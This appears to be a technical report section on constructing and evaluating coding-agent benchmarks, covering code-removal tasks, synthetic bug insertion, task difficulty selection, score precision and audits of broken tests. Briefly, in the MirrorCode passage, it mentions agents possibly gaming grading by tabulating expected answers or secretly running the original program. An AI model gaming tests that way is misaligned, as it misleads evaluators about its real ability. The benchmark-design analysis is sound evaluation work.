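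An earlier benchmark, *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), took 54 Python libraries, emptied every public function and deleted the private ones. Functions counted as public if they had a description in the code. The agent receives the emptied library, its tests and a PDF of its documentation, which can be up to 300,000 tokens long. The method needs unusually well-kept projects, because each library had to have a full user guide, a complete reference to its functions and tests that could cover more than 90% of the code.

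Commit0 lets the agent run the tests that determine its score. This gives the agent useful feedback, but it also means the agent never has to judge for itself whether the work is finished. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) leaves Commit0 out of its experiments for this reason.

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the code released with a computer science paper, deletes the part that implements the paper's main contribution, and requires agents to beat the deleted code. This makes it less useful for an agent to reproduce the original from memory. The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 fields, including databases, robotics and security. All but one, an original codebreaking challenge, start from published code.

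One task uses SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up AI video generation by computing only some of the interactions between parts of the video and estimating the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the functions that choose and compute these interactions, but left the code that calls them. To pass, the agent's version must take at least 4% less time than the original and keep three measures of picture quality within narrow limits. An exact copy of the original would normally be too slow to pass.

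The agent has five hours and can submit patches at any time. A separate judge runs each patch on a set of development workloads and returns a score, but doesn't reveal its tests or the original's results. At the end, the agent picks one patch, and the judge runs it on further, unseen workloads. The patch passes only if it meets the threshold on every measure and every workload. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, more than any other agent.

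This rule ignores how large an improvement is. One task was to look up database entries without revealing which entry the user wants. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, which reduced the data sent per lookup far more than any other passing solution did. Mang and colleagues noticed this only when they read the patches, because neither the pass rate nor the score distinguished it from the others.

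### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A builder can even remove all of the source code. The agent gets a working copy of the program, which it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The grader compares only the two programs' behaviour, so the agent can choose its own structure, and the tests cannot depend on the name of an internal function.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, has 25 such programs, ranging from Unix utilities to bioinformatics tools. The agent receives the documentation and some of the tests as examples. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, because an agent that saw them all could write a table of the right answers instead of a program. The agent solves a task if its program produces exactly the same text as the original in every test. Scoring takes place on a separate system without the original, so a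 solution that secretly runs the original will fail.

These tasks are much larger than a typical bug fix. One target, gotree, is a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code and over 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests but failed a rare case in a command for editing dates, so they do not count as solved under MirrorCode's rule. A run on one of the largest targets lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

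*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) has 200 tasks of this type, which took much less manual work to create. An agent compiles each program, removes the source code and writes tests by trying many inputs and recording the results. It tracks which lines of the original code the tests reach, and keeps adding tests to reach the rest. The pipeline discards any test that the original program fails or that a dummy program passes. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests reached 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests.

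The agent that writes the tests can read the source code, while the agent under evaluation can see neither the code nor the tests. Yang and colleagues reply that the evaluated agent can run any command on the original program and observe the result. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that uses an undocumented option. But an agent may have no reason to try an unusual combination of inputs, and it fails the task if it fails a single test. An agent with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass all of them only 46% of the time.

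None of the nine models in the original evaluation fully rebuilt a program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Newer models get much closer. Lyu and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% of the tests on atlas, a database tool and one of the harder targets.

Matching a program's behaviour is also weak evidence of good code. Of the solutions that passed at least three-quarters of the tests, 60% had one to three code files, while the original programs had a median of 15. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a solution could be far slower than the original and still pass. Programmers rarely have a finished program without its source code. The closest everyday work is probably moving old software to a new language, but the programmer can usually read the old code in that case.

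### Inserting bugs by machine

A builder can also introduce a bug into working code instead of removing a feature. The same lead authors had done this a year earlier in *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), mainly to produce training data. They set up one environment for each of 128 Python projects, introduced bugs in several ways, and kept each bug that made at least one passing test fail. The original code serves as the solution.

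| Method | How it breaks the code | Share that break a test | Tasks | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | A model adds a bug to a function | 56% | 17,887 | 3 |
| LM Rewrite | A model rewrites a function from its name and description | 35% | 4,173 | 24 |
| Procedural | A script makes random edits, such as removing a loop | 40% | 15,641 | 5 |
| Combine | A script merges several bugs from the same file or module | 97% | 10,092 | 11 |
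| PR Mirror | A model undoes an old pull request in the current code | 34% | 2,344 | 14 |

SWE-smith's 50,137 tasks cost $1,360, or under 3 cents each, and took about 20 hours of one author's time. That money covered written issues for only 10,000 of the tasks. SWE-smith also avoids having to install old software, because it puts every bug into a recent version of the project.

A model writes the issue after seeing the bug, the test results and the code of one failing test. The issue includes a short program, based on that test, that reproduces the bug. Users who report bugs seldom know exactly what will fail, so these issues probably make the bugs easier to find than users' reports would.

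It is less clear how closely the bugs resemble human mistakes. A programmer may misunderstand a requirement or overlook a rare case, whereas a script that deletes a loop often causes an obvious failure. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on successful solutions to each type of bug and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 9.2% of the tasks after training on bugs made by undoing pull requests, 8.8% with bugs made by rewriting functions and 8.6% with bugs made by random edits, but only 5.7% with bugs that a model had added on request. The differences among the top three are within the margin of error. The result suggests that some artificial bugs are useful for training, but a benchmark also needs failures that are typical of real work, which this experiment did not measure.

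*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make the bugs more natural by reversing real bug fixes and training a model on them to turn correct code into faulty code. In comparisons of which bugs were more likely to occur in real development, the two versions of this method won 55.9% and 61.2% of the time, a modest improvement.

### Authored and mined tasks compared

Expert-written tasks take far more work than automatically generated ones. FrontierCode took 40 hours per task, while all of SWE-smith took about 20 hours. The model calls for automated mining also cost only a few cents per task. Automatic methods can therefore supply the tens of thousands of tasks that training requires, while experts write one or two hundred.

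The choice of tasks matters more when the set is small. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, running the agents again would move a model's score by 0.4 to 1.9 points, but using a different but equally reasonable set of 100 tasks could move it by 3.3 to 5.5 points. Repeating the runs cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from task choice, and adding tasks is expensive.

Writing new tasks costs more than mining them, but it gives builders control over the request, the solution and the grader. A person who writes all three can make sure they are consistent, and can test the grader with wrong solutions before any agent sees the task. Mining doesn't give builders this control, which is why SWE-bench needed heavy screening.

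Mined tasks are more clearly authentic than tasks written by experts, who can only judge what a team might want. The unresolved issues in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* come close to combining the two, since a real user asked for the change and only the solution is new. Tasks made by removing code or inserting bugs are further from ordinary development, because they start from a version of the project that no programmer ever had to work on.

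Authored tasks also depend on the preferences of a few people. Of the 39 experts who contributed to *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, only 17 have tasks in the final set, about six each. FrontierCode has a similar ratio. Each author decides which requirements are essential and how much weight to give the others, so an agent that shares the author's habits will do better. Mined tasks reflect their maintainers' preferences too, as the scikit-learn task with the exact warning message showed, but they can come from thousands of projects, so individual preferences are more likely to cancel out.

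Many of the organisations that write tasks have something to sell. Toptal supplies expert engineers, and it argues in its paper that good benchmarks need them. The argument may still be right, and OpenAI reached much the same view after auditing SWE-Bench Pro. But Toptal has little reason to find out whether a cheaper process would work as well.

Cognition has a more direct conflict of interest, because it ranks its own model, SWE-2, on FrontierCode. However, among the eight models that Cognition compares on both versions, SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on 2.0. Outsiders still have few ways to check the benchmark, because Cognition does not plan to release the tasks and Epoch AI's published scores come from Cognition's own data. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% reduction in errors, but they describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted than on SWE-Bench Pro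 and in another as fewer grading errors of all kinds than on other leading benchmarks.

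## Selecting tasks hard enough to tell agents apart

A task can be hard because the change is large, because it would take a programmer a long time, or because agents usually fail it. These often go together, but a programmer can spend a day looking for the one wrong line behind a crash, and a 300-line change may be the same simple edit made in 100 places. A benchmark ranks agents by their failures, but a builder can only learn how often agents fail a task by running them. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. Many builders therefore begin with the size of the change or an estimate of the working time, since they can get both without running agents.

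### The size and shape of a change

Deng and colleagues required at least 10 changed lines for each SWE-Bench Pro task, to exclude the one- and two-line fixes that make up about a third of SWE-bench Verified. In their tests, resolve rates fell sharply as tasks touched more files, and the gap between strong and weak models widened beyond three files. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still resolved more than 10% of the tasks that touch ten or more files, while open-weight models resolved almost none. Only 20 to 30 tasks touch that many files, so 10% is two or three successes.

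Line counts can overstate the work. Every task in FeatureBench needs more than 100 lines, but Shayanfar and colleagues found that 33.8% of the lines in its reference solutions are comments and function descriptions, which normally don't affect test results. Agents can also solve a task differently from the reference solution. In about 60 to 70% of the successful runs by Alibaba's Qwen models, the agent changed more than twice as many files as the reference solution.

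A line count also doesn't show where the lines are, so Shayanfar and colleagues describe each reference solution by a Spread-Novelty-Centrality profile of seven measures in three groups. They computed it for 2,487 tasks from five Python benchmarks and compared it with the results of 14,922 runs by three Claude and three Qwen models.

Spread describes how a change is distributed over files and folders. One of its two measures, normalized entropy, is high when the edits are even. If a patch changes $n$ files, and file $k$ has a share $p_k$ of the changed lines, the entropy is

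$$H_n=-\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

If a patch changes 90 lines in one file and 10 in another, its entropy is $0.9\times0.152+0.1\times3.322=0.47$. If it changes 50 lines in each, its entropy is 1. A patch to a single file scores 0 by definition. Dividing by $\log_2 n$ makes patches with different numbers of files comparable, but a patch that edits ten files equally then scores the same as one that edits two files equally.

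The other Spread measure, radius, is the share of the project's folders that contain a changed file, either directly or in a subfolder. If $\mathrm{Anc}(f)$ is the set of folders above file $f$, and $D$ is the set of all folders in the project, then

$$R=\frac{\left|\bigcup_f \mathrm{Anc}(f)\right|}{|D|}.$$

In a project with 40 folders, a patch to two files in `src/auth` reaches two folders, `src` and `src/auth`, so its radius is 0.05. If one of the files were in `docs/guide` instead, the patch would reach four folders and the radius would be 0.10.

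Novelty is the share of the changed lines that are additions:

$$\text{Novelty}=\frac{\text{lines added}}{\text{lines added}+\text{lines deleted}}.$$

The username fix in Django deletes two lines and adds two, so it scores 0.5. FeatureBench's tasks score close to 1 because the agent restores code that the builders deleted. A high score doesn't mean the agent has to invent anything.

Centrality describes how busy and how connected the affected code is. Its churn measure is the share of recent commits that touched any of the files in the patch. If $C_{180}$ is the set of commits from the 180 days before the base commit, and $S$ is the set of files that the patch changes, then

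$$\text{Churn}=\frac{|\{c\in C_{180}:\ \text{files}(c)\cap S\neq\emptyset\}|}{|C_{180}|}.$$

Churn is the share of recent commits that touched the changed files, so if 30 of the last 200 commits did, churn is 0.15. Fan-in is the share of the project's import links that lead to the changed modules, and fan-out is the share that lead from them. Mass is the share of the project's code in the changed functions, with extra weight for complicated logic.

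For all six models, failed runs tended to involve changes that were more spread out and affected more central code. Failures were more concentrated than successes in the middle of the novelty range, where a patch both adds and removes code. Changing existing behaviour may be harder than adding to it, but Shayanfar and colleagues could not rule out other differences among the tasks as the cause.

None of the seven measures predicts failure well on its own. Shayanfar and colleagues report Cramér's V, which is 0 when a measure has no association with the outcome and 1 when it determines the outcome. Across models and measures, V ranges from 0.14 to 0.35. Entropy has the strongest association for every model, at 0.23 to 0.35. Squaring V gives the share of the variation in outcomes associated with a measure, which is 5 to 12% for entropy.

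Even these associations may be partly misleading, because the tests pool all five benchmarks, and one of them supplies 56% of the tasks. A trait that happens to be common in a difficult benchmark would appear linked to failure. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, give some reason to suspect this for Centrality. They trained a statistical model to predict failure rates from 151 features of a task and tested it on groups of tasks left out of training. The part of the prediction based on the size and structure of the change had a correlation of 0.41 with the actual failure rate, compared with only 0.03 for the part based on the code's dependencies and history. However, size may have absorbed some of the effect of Centrality, since large changes often touch central code.

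Their results also suggest that a task's difficulty depends little on how long or messy the issue is. Features of the issue text alone had a correlation of 0.05 with failure, compared with 0.35 for features that measure how far the issue is from the solution, such as whether it mentions the names the solution uses. With all the features combined, the predicted order of difficulty had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.62 with the true order. A size threshold is a reasonable way to remove trivial tasks, but it will keep many easy ones.

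### How long the work would take a person

The developers who screened SWE-bench for OpenAI also estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The estimate covered understanding the issue, finding a solution and writing it. If the issue was too vague, they could assume that someone had clarified what to do but not how to do it. They chose among four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours.

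The developers could look at the reference solution while they answered, and a bug seems simpler after you have seen the fix. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a small check in which METR had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four of the tasks were in the shortest band, and these took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may have known the projects less well than the developers were asked to assume.

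*BRIDGE* (2026) instead infers human working time from the results of AI models. It estimates around 4 to 15 minutes per task for SWE-bench Verified, with a few tasks as long as 64 hours, whereas developers had placed about half the tasks in the band from 15 minutes to an hour. The developers' bands are therefore better for ranking tasks than for measuring how long they take. Brand and Denain report that the average number of changed lines rises across the three shortest bands, from 5 to 14 to 50.

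Until recently, the bands also predicted agents' success well. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models, published results for 88 configurations on SWE-bench Verified, most of which used the same simple scaffold. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of seven configurations resolved in each band, except the longest band, which has only three tasks.

| Model | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | All tasks |
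|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 46 | 28 | 14 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 48 | 14 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5 | 84 | 65 | 26 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 81 | 50 | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93 | 88 | 74 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 97 | 95 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98 | 97 | 90 | 97.0 |

The tasks that separate two models depend on how strong the models are. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT OSS 120B by 27 points on the shortest tasks but did no better on the long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 1 point on the shortest tasks and by 24 on the long ones. Task length no longer matters much for the best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, resolved all 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band. Memorized solutions may explain part of this. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

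Builders can respond with much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks that experts estimate would take a person 40 to 400 hours. But a task that is quick for a person can still be hard for an agent. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer use, 44.4% of the tasks that take a skilled user under 30 minutes were hard for agents, compared with 76.3% of those that take over two hours. Many of the short tasks depend on reading a screen and clicking in the right place, which matters less in most coding work.

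### How well a task separates agents

A task cannot tell agents apart if all of them solve it or none do, because it adds the same amount to every score. Suppose ten agents attempt a task and five solve it. Each of the five that solve it can be told apart from each of the five that fail, so the task separates 25 of the 45 possible pairs of agents. If nine agents solve it, it separates only nine pairs. In general, a task that a share $p$ of $N$ agents solve separates $N^2p(1-p)$ pairs. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the outcome, and it is largest, at 0.25, when half the agents succeed.

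Unsolved tasks can make up a large part of a benchmark. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), 12 configurations each attempted 239 mined tasks three times, and 61 of the tasks (26%) went unsolved in all 36 attempts. Dropping such tasks saves money and raises scores, but it barely helps to tell agents apart. An agent that leads another by 7.4 points on all 239 tasks would lead by about 10 points on the other 178, but the margin of error would grow in nearly the same proportion.

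It also matters which agents succeed. A builder can check this with the correlation between success on a task and the score on all the others. If $x_{ij}$ is 1 when agent $i$ solves task $j$ and 0 otherwise, the correlation for task $j$, taken across agents, is

$$r_j=\operatorname{corr}\left(x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k\neq j}x_{ik}\right).$$

Suppose six agents score 80, 70, 60, 40, 30 and 20% on the rest of a benchmark. If the top three solve a task and the others fail, $r_j$ is 0.93. If the agents with 70, 40 and 20% solve it instead, $r_j$ is −0.31. Both tasks have the maximum variance and separate nine pairs of agents, but the second puts six of those pairs in the wrong order. A negative value may indicate a broken grader, or a skill that otherwise strong agents lack. A builder should look into results like the one on the job-cancelling task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, where DeepSeek V4.1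 Flash did far better than Claude Opus 5.5.

A single task is weak evidence of an agent's ability, even when the task works properly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the average correlation between two tasks' results was 0.29 in a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and 0.03 in a web-browsing benchmark. An agent that solves one coding task is therefore only somewhat more likely than other agents to solve another.

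A common way to put agents and tasks on one scale is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In the version that Ge and colleagues use, agent $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the result of such a task gives the most information about the agent. A task set meant for the strongest agents therefore needs tasks that those agents solve about half the time.

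Based on this, Ndzomga proposed saving money by testing new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved. In eight agent benchmarks, this rule removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking, doing so better than selecting random tasks or the hardest ones. But it failed for SciCode, a science-programming benchmark with only four tasks in that range. The selection also has to be updated as agents improve, because tasks that are moderately difficult now will become easy.

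Tasks with pass rates far from 50% can also tell agents apart. *OpenGameEval* (2026) has 84 tasks in a game engine and estimates how steeply the chance of success on each one rises with ability. Seven tasks were clearly steeper than the median, and their pass rates ranged from 14 to 90%. Ndzomga's rule would have discarded six of the seven. The steepness estimates are very uncertain, so pass rates are still useful for a first selection, but a builder with enough results should also check how well success on each task correlates with success on the rest.

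All of this assumes that different agents find the same tasks hard. Lee and colleagues checked this with 125 agents that had attempted all of SWE-bench Verified. They split the agents into two groups, ranked the tasks by failure rate in each, and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.92 between earlier and later agents, 0.89 between weaker and stronger ones, and 0.81 between agents using OpenAI's models and those using Anthropic's. The last comparison involved only 21 agents, which probably lowered the figure.

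A builder can roughly predict how hard tasks are before running any agents on them. Ge and colleagues had a language model grade each task based on its issue, solution, tests and code, for instance on how much specialist knowledge the task requires, and used the grades to predict difficulty. They tested the method on SWE-Bench Pro after training only on other benchmarks. Given one successful and one failed attempt, it assigned the higher chance of success to the successful one 70% of the time, compared with 57% for a simple baseline and 91% for a model fitted to the actual results. The method may be accurate enough to choose which candidates to test first, but a builder should still run agents before the final selection.

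### How large a gap the tasks can detect

The variance also determines the precision of a whole score. For any resolve rate $p$, not just one half, the standard error over $M$ independent tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}.$$

For an agent that solves 60% of tasks, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.2 with 500. A 95% confidence interval extends nearly two standard errors either way, or about 10 points with 100 tasks and 4 with 500.

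A comparison of two agents on the same tasks is more precise, because only the tasks on which they differ affect the gap. Let $u$ be the share that only one agent solves and $v$ the share that only the other solves. The standard error of the gap, $u-v$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{u+v-(u-v)^2}{M}}.$$

Suppose the agents score 60% and 55%, with $u=0.15$ and $v=0.10$. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5.0 points, and the 95% interval for the 5-point gap runs from about −5 to 15. With 500 tasks, it runs from 0.6 to 9.4, which just excludes zero. Tasks from the same project tend to have similar results, so the real intervals are usually wider.

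Counting repeated attempts as if they were extra tasks makes a score look more precise than it is. *SWE-Marathon* makes five attempts at each of its 20 tasks and calculates its error bars using the formula for a single score, with $M$ set to all 100 attempts. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, this gives a standard error of 4.0 points. But if the agent gets the same result on every attempt at a given task, there are only 20 independent results, and the standard error is 8.9 points. The correct standard error for a new set of similar tasks is between these two values.

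The seven models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* span 35 points, from 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 32.2% for Grok 4.6. Reruns move their scores by less than 2 points, but a different choice of tasks could move them by up to 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra looks meaningful when compared with the variation between reruns, but the interval for the lead is −1.4 to 9.7 points when the choice of tasks is taken into account. The two models' scores differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six, so a different set of tasks could easily reverse their order.

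The larger gaps are more reliable. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 17.2 points, with an interval of 11.8 to 22.1. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* can't separate the bottom three models, which are within 1.3 points of each other. Four of the models span 34.8 points on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* but were within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE, a set of 113 authored tasks. The benchmarks also differ in scoring and scaffold, so the tasks may account for only part of the difference.

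FrontierCode offers a closer comparison, because Cognition reports results for the same eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
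| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the top and bottom models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8 in version 2.0. Most of the growth is in the top two models' lead over the third, which rose from 3.3 to 14.2 points. The spread among the other six grew less, from 6.1 to 10.9 points. Version 2.0 is clearly better at distinguishing the two leaders from the rest, but the leaders are only 2.7 points apart, a difference that would be hard to tell from chance even with several hundred tasks.

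### Keeping the tasks that current models fail

A builder who wants a hard set can run current models on a large pool of tasks and keep the ones they fail. Toptal chose the final 100 tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* by their difficulty for current frontier models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which tests accounting work, had 599 candidate tasks, but frontier models scored so high on them that little room remained to separate the models. The tasks were grouped into simulated workplaces, and the builders kept the ten workplaces whose 16 hardest tasks had the lowest average scores across Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

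This leaves headroom, which is room for scores to rise before the benchmark saturates. But the hardest tasks do not necessarily separate models best, as Lu and colleagues' results for the first version of FrontierCode show. They report scores for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4% on these sets, and Kimi K2.6 scored 37%, 16% and 3.8%. If each model used the same settings throughout, simple subtraction gives its score on each third of the tasks:

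| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% | 8 points |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% | 27 points |
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% | 10 points |

The middle third of tasks by difficulty separates the two models almost three times as well as the hardest third. The hardest tasks contribute little to a comparison today, but they will become more useful as models improve, so a builder who wants a benchmark to last has good reason to include them.

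Selecting the tasks that a model failed can also be unfair to that model. Suppose two equally good models each solve 600 tasks in a pool of 1,000: both solve 450, each solves 150 that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 250. If the builder keeps only the 400 tasks that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% on the new set and the second scores 37.5% (150 of 400). Running the first model again would raise its score somewhat, because some of its failures were due to chance, but the failures that reflect its real weaknesses would remain. Using both models for the selection treats them equally, but it favours any third model with different weaknesses.

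In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 different models to filter easy questions out of language-understanding tests. Stronger filtering models produced harder sets, but the ranking of the evaluated models could change with the choice of filtering model. The filter also kept too many questions whose answers people disagreed about. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

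*Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with a deliberately difficult set of texts ranking models better than a random set. The two findings are compatible. If models already do well on most of a pool, removing the easy tasks moves the average score closer to the middle of the range, where tasks separate models best. The benefit disappears once the filter leaves mainly tasks that nearly every model fails.

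For coding agents, the bias is probably moderate, since Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mostly struggle with the same tasks. But even a moderate bias can change the ranking of models with close scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tried each task on Claude Opus 5 while building it. If the final selection also relied on that model, the set could understate the performance of its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, relative to GPT-6 Astra, and their 3.6-point gap is small enough for this to matter.

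Builders can reduce bias against the models used to select tasks by using models from several developers and averaging repeated attempts. Naming the models lets readers allow for the remaining bias. A minimum change size, like the one in SWE-Bench Pro, avoids selecting directly against any model, but it favours agents that are good at large changes. Any filter that keeps tasks because agents fail them will also keep broken tasks.

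### Stricter criteria or larger changes

Lu and colleagues say they made FrontierCode difficult through its quality standards rather than by requiring larger changes. They point out that its reference solutions are smaller than those in benchmarks such as DeepSWE, yet agents score lower on it. The maintainer reviews that METR organised support the idea that small tasks can be demanding, because the reference solutions in that study averaged about 17 changed lines. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and METR adjusted for how often they rejected the original human patches.

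Strict criteria are also more practical than larger tasks, which take longer to run and leave more design choices open. With a detailed rubric, a small task can test whether an agent follows the project's conventions and writes useful tests.

The comparison with DeepSWE is weak evidence, though, because the two benchmarks have different tasks and scoring rules. FrontierCode 2.0 is also inconclusive. It has more blockers than before, but its reference solutions are also much larger and touch 67% more files, in codebases that are 25% larger. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores and widened the gaps.

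FrontierCode gives a score of zero if an agent fails any blocker, so adding blockers also lowers scores automatically. If a task has seven independent blockers, an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each one passes all seven 70% of the time, and an agent with an 80% chance does so 21% of the time. With ten blockers, an increase like the one in version 2.0, the figures fall to 60% and 11%. The task is harder for both agents, but the gap between them is still 49 percentage points.

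Strict scoring rules can narrow the gaps between models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, removing the blockers and gates would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score by 3.7 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by 1.1, and would widen the gap between the best and worst of the seven models from 35.1 to 37.4 points. The strongest models lose the most under these rules because they have more credit to lose when they fail a blocker.

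All-or-nothing scoring affects weaker models more. The four lowest-scoring models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* earned full credit in at most 3.8% of their runs, so a pass-or-fail score would have put them all near the bottom. With partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 40.0% and Qwen 3.8 Max, the next best of the four, scores 33.5%. Stricter criteria are a good way to make small tasks harder, but whether they also separate agents better depends on the scoring rule and on how often the agents meet the criteria. The most direct test would be to grade the same patches with and without the extra criteria and compare the rankings and their margins of error.

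## Checking that a hard task is also a fair one

When every agent fails a task, the task may be very difficult, or its tests may reject correct solutions. The resolve rate is zero either way, so a builder has to compare the request with the tests and ask whether a competent programmer could pass them with only the request and the code.

Issues and pull requests often fail this check because people write them to collaborate. Someone who files an issue expects questions, and contributors settle many details in a discussion that the agent never sees. The programmer who fixes the problem then writes tests for the finished code, which is enough for the project because nobody there needs to solve the problem again. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, points out that such tests confirm one particular change and do not set a standard for every valid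 solution.

According to *Relic* (2026), a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If the request is to support JSON and CSV files, the tests can use a JSON file that the agent has never seen, but they can't require support for a third format.

### Four kinds of flaw

OpenAI sorts broken tasks into four categories. One is overly strict tests, which enforce implementation details that the request doesn't mention and so reject working code. The task pylint-dev__pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user points out that Pylint's diagram tool ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declares `a` as a string with the default value `None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

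The merged fix added a function, `get_annotation`, that the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. An agent that produces the right diagram without a function of that name fails, because the import error stops Python from loading the test file. Jimenez and colleagues designed a filter to remove tasks like this, but this one got past both the filter and the human screening for SWE-bench Verified.

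A request is underspecified if it leaves out something that the tests enforce and that the agent can't reasonably infer. In sympy__sympy-18199, the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` should find every $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. According to the issue, it misses $x=0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, since 17 divides both $0^5$ and $17\times17$.

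The pull request fixed this issue and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the agent is told only about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

A misleading request points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In one SWE-Bench Pro task from Open Library, the agent has to write table-of-contents entries as formatted text. The request specifies one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the request fails.

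Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete solution can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, in which the agent adds a cache to store data for reuse. The tests cover only error cases. A solution would pass even if its function for reading the cache always returned false and its function for writing to the cache did nothing. This flaw raises scores, whereas the other three usually lower them.

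A strict test and an underspecified request are often the same problem, in which the test depends on a detail that the request leaves out. A builder could fix the Pylint task by giving the agent the function's name or by rewriting the test so that it doesn't need the name.

### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked functions that the request didn't mention in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

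The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit also skipped the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it could find many of the flaws that made OpenAI's scores too low but few of those that made them too high.

The July audit of SWE-Bench Pro started from all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the requests, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

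- Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task several times with access to the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

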